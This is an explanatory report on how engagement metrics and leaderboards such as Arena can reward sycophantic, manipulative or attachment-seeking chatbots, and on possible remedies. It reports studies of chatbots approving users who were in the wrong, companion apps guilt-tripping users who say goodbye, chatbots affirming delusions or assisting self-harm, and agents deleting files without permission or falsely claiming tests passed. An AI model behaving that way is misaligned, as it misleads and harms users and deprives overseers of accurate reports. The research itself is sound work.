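Kleinberg and his co-authors divide a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The person looks at one item after another, such as posts in a feed. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self carries on with probability p each time. On average,

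length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit the person wanted, and the second covers the part they would rather have skipped. Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
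| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Both of the middle rows lengthen visits from 10 items to 13, so a test that measured only length would give the two changes the same score, even though one raises the value of a visit by 30% and the other cuts it by 60%. In the last row, a visit would leave the reflective self worse off, so the person gives up the product. Visits are longest just before that point, at 15 items, when they are worth nothing to the user.

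Many changes make a product both better and harder to leave, and warmth in a chatbot may be one of them. If v also rises by 0.4 × p in this example, the user does best at p = 0.5, where visits last 11 items and are worth 6. The longest visits last 18 or 19 items and are again worth nothing. In this case, a company would help its users by raising engagement a little, but not by raising it as far as possible.

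The model also gives some support to OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. In it, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so people come back only if they expect a visit to be worthwhile. But that assumes they open the app deliberately and can predict how the visit will go. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out one feature of addiction, that past use can change how much a person wants the product later. If use creates the wish for more, a return visit is much weaker evidence of value.

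Social media provides some evidence that people return to things that aren't good for them. Kleinberg and his co-authors cite experiments in which people who stopped using it became no less happy, and some became happier. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected with the newest tweets from accounts people followed. The ranking showed people more political content that was angry and hostile, and they did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

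Chatbots differ from feeds in ways that could make the problem smaller or larger. A feed supplies the next post automatically, whereas a chatbot's user has to write another message, which gives them more chances to stop. Many users also arrive with a task and leave when it is done. But a feed can only show posts that already exist, while a chatbot writes new replies for each user and can take their side in an argument or ask them not to end the conversation.

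### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what happens when a chatbot approves of whatever the user did. They first found that eleven chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The chatbots also sided with the writer, on average, in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

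They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight exchanges with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received approval felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher, trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

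The effects on judgement were larger when people only imagined being in a dispute. Among these participants, those told that the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those told it came from a person, but were influenced just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

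In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the flattering chatbot with a harsh one, which they told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People unsurprisingly preferred approval, but they might have liked a fair-minded chatbot just as much. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who saw no need to apologise may have been right. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's stance can change how people judge their own behaviour after a single conversation, but they don't show whether flattering advice is worse than no advice.

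The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval. A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. In one of them, people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, while a fourth group used none. This design can separate the effect of flattery from the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. The paper's main finding is that, over time, sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less rewarding. If so, the harm is to relationships outside the chat, which preference votes and usage figures would not measure.

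### Staying after saying goodbye

When people keep chatting after saying goodbye, they spend time they had not planned to spend. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a character and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing product called Flourish, never used such tactics.

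The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six answers. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
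| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| Plea that the companion exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

The hint worked by making people curious. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who received it were much more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat. Other replies kept people typing partly by making them angry. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply and found that three-quarters of the users repeated, often politely, that they wanted to leave.

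An extra 80 seconds matters little to one person, and most chats don't end with a goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% included one. The experiment's implications for A/B tests are more worrying. In a separate survey of 1,137 people, the plea and the grabbed arm made users far more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that tracked retention would have a reason to remove them. The hint, which had produced the most extra time, had no such effect. ChatGPT's "You'll never believe…" endings used the same trick as the hint.

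De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies design these replies to keep users, and the apps earn more when people use them for longer. But the audit can't show where the behaviour came from. A chatbot could also learn clingy behaviour from romantic fiction, or from training on replies that kept earlier users talking.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

The best evidence on whether people benefit from the chatbots they prefer or become attached to is a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal.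 Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | No reliable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 points |
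| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No reliable difference |

Preference votes collected after the first session would have overstated the warm versions' lasting advantage almost threefold. The gap narrowed because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones better. Warmth also improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

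People still became more attached. The researchers compared how each person's ratings changed and found that 23% grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, a pattern they describe as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. Among people who also talked about emotional subjects, there was one more for every 11.

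"Dependency" may be too strong a word for this. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and for 45% of people liking and sadness rose together, as they might in an ordinary friendship. The trial also found no average harm or benefit from warmth, even though people wanted more of the chatbot. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction over a month.

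Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate setting of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so making a typical model somewhat warmer would probably have increased both.

In PRISM-X, the blind comparison of preference-trained models, participants said they would pay 33 cents a week more for the version trained on pooled preferences than for the ordinary one, although no money changed hands. But even within a single hour, votes and engagement can favour different models. Kirk and colleagues found that a person's stated favourite matched the one suggested by their behaviour, such as how much they wrote, only 30% to 39% of the time. With four models to choose from, chance alone would give 25%.

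The same experiment tested for a feedback loop in sycophancy. When a chatbot's message was more sycophantic, the user's next message tended to contain slightly more praise or requests for approval, and the chatbot then became more sycophantic. The coefficients were 0.06 from chatbot to user and 0.15 from user to chatbot. Multiplying them suggests that less than 1% of an initial rise in sycophancy would return through the loop. The pattern is real but too weak to make an ordinary conversation increasingly sycophantic on its own.

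### Loneliness and heavy use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The heaviest users were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Lonely people may have talked to it more, so the result does not show that heavy use made anyone lonely.

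Other experiments have found that chatbots help. De Freitas and his co-authors, who are critical of companion apps, report from earlier work that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In part of that work, people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. The trial doesn't show whether the chatbot worked as well as a therapist.

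These benefits don't necessarily conflict with the British trial, which found no benefit from warmth. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely a month later, and the lift in mood in that trial also faded. The participants differed too, since a random sample of adults includes many who aren't lonely and have little to gain. And a therapy chatbot is built for a different purpose from a general chatbot that has been made friendlier.

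The subject of the conversation mattered too. The British researchers randomly assigned people to talk about their emotions or about politics. After four weeks, the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had used the chatbot only once, the emotional group was no worse off, while the politics group had improved. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm and only took up time that people could have spent on something better.

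Usefulness is also the usual reason people return to a chatbot. Returning for help with a spreadsheet doesn't indicate a lack of self-control. In the British trial, people rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful, and their ratings of both changed little over the month. Engagement becomes suspect when it rises without a rise in helpfulness.

### People who notice the flattery

Many users find flattery irritating, which gives companies a commercial reason to limit it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it didn't. Others pretended to be somebody else, asked a second chatbot or instructed ChatGPT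 to be more critical.

About 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and 1.4% mentioned addiction. These are keyword estimates from posts the researchers found by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they don't show how common such views are among ChatGPT's users. The forum's members probably also think about chatbots more than most people.

Their complaints seem to contradict the advice experiments, in which people trusted the approving chatbot more. Participants called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as others said this of the disapproving one. The difference may be that regular users have seen ChatGPT praise everything, whereas someone having a single conversation about their own quarrel takes a chatbot's approval as a judgement based on the facts. This is only a conjecture, and long experience didn't put off GPT-4o's most loyal users.

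Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation as emotional support, and argue against removing it entirely. Other users in the same forum thought these people were the most likely to become dependent on it. Both views are plausible, because someone with no one else to talk to may gain the most from a kind answer and also find it hardest to do without one later.

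### Severe harm to a few people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* studied people whose experiences tend not to show up in averages, analysing 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Many of them were members of a support group. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, such as believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and one died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and every user expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or friendship towards it.

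Chatbots sent some of the romantic messages that tended to precede long conversations. Once a user had expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. It was also 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged them or pointed them to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted them in about 10%.

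The researchers chose logs that contained delusions and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so these figures don't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. People who were already becoming ill may have talked to chatbots more and steered them towards strange subjects. Whatever the cause, a chatbot fails the user when it agrees with a delusion or assists with self-harm, and the logs show this happening repeatedly. Because these people used the chatbots so heavily, a company that looked only at engagement would have counted them among its most satisfied customers.

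The logs also can't show how common such cases are, and ordinary trials are far too small to find out. Suppose a chatbot lowered the emotional health of one user in a thousand by two standard deviations, a severe decline, and left everyone else unchanged. The average would fall by 0.002 standard deviations, well inside the British trial's margin of error, and only about two of its 2,028 participants would be affected. Among a billion weekly users, the same rate would affect a million people. Only companies hold records large enough to detect harm at that rate, and the study's authors want them to share anonymised data on such cases with independent researchers, including borderline cases where nobody reported harm.

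## How could satisfaction be measured without rewarding engagement for its own sake?

The leaderboard is the easiest place to intervene, because one change to Arena's rules affects every company that competes there. But most proposals for Arena make the votes count more fairly without changing what they measure, so even a perfectly fair contest would still reward whatever visitors like at first sight.

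### Correcting for luck and multiple entries

Critics of Arena's private testing wanted it to publish the score of every variant, including those the developer withdrew. Readers could then correct for the luck in the winner's score. In the earlier example, 64% of the winner's lead over the average was real. If ten variants averaged 1,480 and the top one scored 1,511, the best estimate of its true score would be 1,500. Arena could publish that corrected figure without naming the other nine variants, so companies would not have to reveal unreleased products.

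*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes a correction of this kind for fixed benchmarks. Its method, RULER, adjusts each score for the luck that probably helped the model reach its rank, then puts models that the data can't separate into the same tier. Collecting more data also works, but halving the expected inflation in the top model's score takes about four times as many test tasks.

Another approach, described in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), is to have each developer rank its own models and let no model score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If a developer ranked model a above model b, and votes gave a 1,480 and b 1,500, Arena would lower b's score to 1,480. If the developer has to submit its ranking before it sees any scores, its highest score will always be that of the model it ranked first, so entering more variants can't raise that score.

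The rule depends on honest rankings, but a developer may have a reason to lie. Suppose its best model is proprietary and has no chance of topping the main leaderboard, but its second-best could win the separate ranking of open models. Under an honest ranking, an unlucky score for the first would lower the second's score, so the developer does better by reversing their order. A false ranking can badly distort the leaderboard no matter how many votes come in. The paper therefore also describes a version that overrides the developer's ranking once the votes clearly show which model is stronger.

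Limiting how many models each company can enter would also make it harder to raise a model's rank by adding copies of a rival. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding ten copies of whichever rival most favoured a particular model. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, though gains of one to seven places were more typical. The copies affect the ranking just as model C did in the example with programmers and writers. Even with a limit, companies could still help each other, deliberately or not.

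### Letting users choose what counts

Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people choose the kinds of prompt they care about, weight each one and see how the ranking changes. Someone choosing a chatbot for a legal office could ignore the third of the data that concerns programming. Ten people tried the interface and found it useful for questioning the overall ranking, but a study that small can't show whether they went on to choose better models.

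Narrow categories also contain too few votes to compare models precisely. The researchers sorted 135,634 battles between 53 models into 400 fine-grained topics, or about 13 battles per model per topic. A model's win rate over 13 battles has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Their 53 broader categories give each model about 100 battles per category, which is enough to detect large differences but not to separate the leaders.

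*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) accounts for disagreement among users by testing whether a ranking is locally stable, which roughly means that no sufficiently large group of users would prefer some lower-ranked model to everything above it. The test applies to the top two, the top three and so on down the list. A conventional top ten could consist entirely of excellent programming models, with none that suit novelists. A locally stable ranking would have to include a model novelists like, if there were enough of them. This works well when groups want different things, but if every group likes flattery, the ranking will still include the flattering models each group prefers.

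### Tuning every model before the test

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats benchmarking as a two-stage game. The organiser chooses the rules, and then developers decide how much post-training to devote to the benchmark itself. Each model has a real quality that nobody observes directly, and its developer can use this post-training to inflate the score.

Spending in such contests may never stabilise. Suppose there are two developers and nearly all the reward goes to whoever is slightly ahead. If they are level, each gains by spending a little more. If one is far ahead and the other has given up, the one that gave up can gain by spending enough to overtake the leader. Whatever the two budgets are, at least one developer can gain by changing its own, so spending on the benchmark keeps changing and the ranking is a poor guide to quality.

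One remedy is for the organiser to tune every model for the test in the same way before running the test. Suppose a model of quality 70 has gained eight of the ten points that preparation can add, while a rival of quality 75 has had no preparation. The weaker model wins, 78 to 75. If the organiser trains both on the same practice material until each has all ten points, the stronger one wins, 85 to 80. Preparing in advance no longer gives a developer an advantage, so it would do better to improve the model.

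Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend training models before testing them as a default for benchmarks. They observe that tests of similar skills often rank the same models differently, and that models have had different amounts of preparation for each test.

Equal preparation would be awkward to apply to Arena because the organiser would have to train every entrant, and companies don't hand over their proprietary models. The tuned models would also no longer be the ones people can use. The obvious training data for a contest decided by votes is more votes, so equal preparation might teach every model the same flattery, which would be fair to developers but wouldn't help users.

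The way a benchmark combines its results also affects how hard it is to rig. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the ranking used average scores and 22 when it used average win rates. With average scores, a huge gain on one task can make up for weak results on others. Win rates limit this effect because a model can't win more than all of its match-ups on a task.

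A longer answer or a warmer tone can win votes on recipes, essays and tax questions at once, so a developer can raise a model's Arena ranking without working through the topics one by one. Because the ranking is close to an average win rate, training on one task would have little effect on it if performance on the others stayed the same, but these changes affect many tasks together.

### Does competition make chatbots alike?

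If all developers optimise for one score, they might end up with the same chatbot, leaving users who dislike it without an alternative. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models competition between developers who divide their spending among skills such as coding and writing. Each developer tries to maximise its average win rate, weighted by how much each skill counts on the leaderboard, minus its spending.

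In their model, developers that are equally good at turning money into skills can settle on identical strengths. If each has a large enough advantage in something, they can specialise. In one example with two developers and two skills, each developer is four times as productive as the other in one skill, and there is a stable outcome in which each spends all its money on its stronger skill. But in another example, where the leaderboard gives one skill a weight of 65%, two developers with very different methods still end up with almost the same balance of abilities.

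The researchers then looked at Arena's scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. For each developer's best model, they removed the effects of its overall strength and each category's average difficulty to find where it did unusually well or badly. Across all developers, these profiles were barely more alike than profiles made by shuffling the data. Some differences lasted. Cohere's models, for example, kept doing relatively well in creative writing. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the model's quarterly results were always above or always below expectations.

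Developers caught up in categories where they were behind. If a company trailed the leader by ten points more in one category than in another, its next top model tended to gain 4.8 points more in the first. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%.

Usage also spread across more developers. The team matched Arena's scores to traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers in use, which gives little weight to those with tiny shares, grew 2.7-fold. OpenRouter's customers are not typical chatbot users, and some of its traffic comes from software that picks the model automatically.

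This is good evidence that chatbots have not become interchangeable in what they can do, but much weaker evidence that they still differ in manner. If every developer made its models more flattering and this won votes equally in all categories, the shift would disappear when the researchers removed overall strength. Raman and colleagues also don't claim that Arena caused any of these trends, since models and competition developed together.

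Their model suggests that giving a skill more weight on a leaderboard makes that skill worth more investment, so an organiser that wants accurate chatbots can give accuracy some weight.

### Scoring accuracy alongside votes

Arena has tried this since July 2026 with an optional ranking that combines votes and factual accuracy. Software takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. AI agents then look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win. Arena fits a single strength score for each model to both the votes and the factual comparisons, with 25% of the weight on accuracy by default.

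If a model gets 60% of the votes against a rival but only 40% on the factual comparison, it leads by 70 rating points when all the weight is on votes. At the default weight, its combined share is about 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%, and its lead falls to 35 points. It would lose the lead only if its share of the factual comparison fell to 20%. The default penalty for errors is therefore fairly mild, and a clearly popular model can make a good many errors and stay ahead.

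Arena checked more than two million claims and found that 87% of those in ordinary text battles were true. Models that voters liked were only slightly more accurate than others, which is a strong reason to measure preference and accuracy separately. As accuracy was given more weight in the rankings, OpenAI and Grok models held steady or rose, Claude and Gemini models held steady or fell, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply.

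Arena scores an answer with no checkable claims as a tie against an answer whose claims are true, and as a win against one whose claims are false. This removes the penalty for admitting ignorance, and the votes should stop models from dodging every question.

Averaging lets a model raise its score without correcting its errors. An answer with one false claim out of five scores about 80%, and adding five trivial truths raises that to about 90%. The average also gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong release date. The method skips opinions, so "this is a wonderful business plan" doesn't lower a model's score. Style control adjusts for features that may distract voters from errors, while this ranking measures the errors themselves, but neither measures sycophancy.

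### Judging the result of the work

When people give a chatbot a task, a company can check whether the task was done. According to Sacra, Arena's agent mode evaluates models using users' reactions, confirmed successes, whether the model invented tool results and whether it recovered from failed commands. People gave it more than 160,000 tasks in one week.

Arena has also had AI agents use applications that a model built and judge how well they worked. Training a model with these judgments as its only reward raised its Arena score by 50 points, so developers can please voters without training on votes, at least for applications.

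Arena's Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, compares how 27 models behaved in 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models deleted files without permission and falsely claimed to have made checks.

The false claims are the most relevant part of the index. A user who reads that all the tests passed will probably be pleased and may vote for the response, and the simulated booking experiment showed that training on ratings can teach a model to tell exactly this lie. A record of the session shows whether the model ran the tests, so the index catches one kind of falsehood that users may reward with their votes.

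Outcome measures work best for the least worrying uses of chatbots. They are less useful for detecting rare failures and for assessing conversation. Ninety thousand sessions come to about 3,300 per model, so a failure that happens once in a thousand sessions would appear about three times for each model. A conversation about a divorce, for example, leaves no file to inspect.

### Tests for flattery and manipulation

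To test conversation, researchers write situations in which a chatbot could flatter or manipulate the user or encourage the user's attachment, and grade its response. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses 660 prompts to test for six such behaviours, including sycophancy and attempts to keep the user attached. Such tests are quick and cheap to run, but they mostly show how a model behaves in a single answer.

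*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, in multi-turn scenarios that push the model to misbehave. It grades how bad the behaviour was instead of marking it right or wrong. The longer scenarios are a clear improvement because people seldom give up after one refusal.

A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions a company gives it. HumaneBench, released in late 2025, tests whether models respect users' attention and wellbeing with their default settings, with an instruction to put wellbeing first, and with an instruction to disregard it. Most of the models became actively harmful under the last instruction. A model's good score is therefore weak evidence about a companion app built on it if the app's system prompt calls for jealousy and adoration, so somebody has to test the finished app.

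These benchmarks usually use an AI model as the judge, which is practical but not neutral. Arena found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. A company that grades its chatbot with another copy of the same model could easily overlook faults the two share. Using judges from several developers and having people check a sample would reduce the problem.

Developers can also train for the tests. If a benchmark always tests for sycophancy with an absurd business idea, a model may learn to criticise absurd business ideas but keep praising mediocre ones. New scenarios, preferably based on real complaints, are harder to prepare for.

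### Asking people again later

The most direct way to learn what people endorse on reflection is to ask them later. A company could pick a random set of conversations, wait a week or a month, and ask the users whether the advice turned out well and whether they would want the same kind of answer again. The delay matters because first impressions fade. In the British companion trial, for example, the warm chatbots' lead shrank over time.

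A satisfaction survey has to reach people who stopped using the product. Suppose 1,000 people get a new version. A month later, 600 are still using it and 80% of them are satisfied with it, compared with only 20% of the 400 who left. A survey inside the app would find 80% approval, but the true figure is 56%. Paying a smaller random sample of everyone who got the new version to answer would give a better estimate than a million voluntary ratings from loyal users.

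Late ratings have faults too. People forget what the chatbot said, and they may blame or credit it for results that were down to luck. Those who have become attached to it may still approve, as GPT-4o's most devoted users did. To catch harm that users don't recognise, a company would also need to measure outcomes such as sleep, loneliness or time spent with friends, which means asking for sensitive information. It seems better to collect this in a voluntary study with a few thousand paid participants than routinely from everyone.

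### How to use the measures in training and release

A company with these measures still has to decide how to use them to choose which version to release. The usual method is a weighted sum, which lets a large gain on one measure offset a loss on another. For example, version X might raise user approval by three points and fail 12% of sycophancy tests, while version Y raises approval by two points and fails 4%. If each percentage point of failure subtracts 0.1 points, X scores 1.8 and Y scores 1.6, so the company releases X. A rule against releasing any version that fails more than 5% of the tests would exclude X, and the company would release Y instead.

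The fixed limit is the safer rule for launches. Staff under pressure to grow can always argue for a slightly lower weight on sycophancy, but a limit that everyone agreed to beforehand is harder to loosen. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a release is such a limit. This kind of rule only works if the test is good and someone has the authority to block a version that users love.

A company could afford to run such a test on every candidate change, and again after combining the changes. In the earlier example of compounding changes, one change raised the share of flattering answers from 2% to 5%. A test with about 600 conversations per version would detect a rise of that size four times out of five.

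Training on several rewards usually works better than training on one, because a flaw in any single reward is less likely to dominate. Arena trained image models on both preference votes and written criteria, and one of them reached second place on its live leaderboard. This suggests that developers can add explicit standards without losing votes, although image models have little opportunity to flatter users. Extra rewards help most when their errors differ. Votes, thumbs and hearts may all favour cheerful agreement, so adding them together mostly counts the same bias three times.

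Meta's informal limit of 65% on reward-model win rates addresses answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes. Such a cap can't help if the reward model correctly predicts that people prefer to hear they were in the right in a quarrel. For that, the company needs either labels from people who weren't part of the quarrel or a separate penalty for sycophancy.

Long-term satisfaction is an attractive target, but it is slow to measure. A company that releases a model every month and waits a month for each result will always be judging the previous model. Long-term satisfaction is also difficult to train on, for the same reason as return visits. It is more realistic to use it to check the faster measures. If the versions that win on thumbs ratings and A/B tests repeatedly turn out to be ones people regret a month later, the company has reason to trust those measures less.

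### What companies promise and what the law requires

Anthropic has taken a firmer public position than most of its competitors. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 and also uses in training, Anthropic wrote that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. It wanted Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship does them good.

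Like OpenAI's promise about time spent, the constitution does not specify how the company chooses between two models that both behave acceptably. An outside auditor could check this by reading the results of past A/B tests and seeing which metrics the company used to decide each release.

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with disclosure and suicide prevention. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement.

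New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and regular reminders that the companion is not a person. As enacted, neither law forbids companies from training or choosing a chatbot because it raises engagement. The reminders may interrupt a very long session, but someone who opens an app twenty times a day for ten minutes each time would use it for more than three hours without any session reaching the three-hour mark.

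In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The companies must answer, but the orders don't restrict what they can build.

A ban on optimising for engagement would be hard to draft, because regulators couldn't tell a useful chatbot from one that merely keeps people talking by usage figures alone. It would be easier to require large providers to disclose which metrics they used to decide on each release, and to report results for their heaviest users as well as the average. Companies already have these numbers, and researchers could compare them with evidence of what happened to the users.
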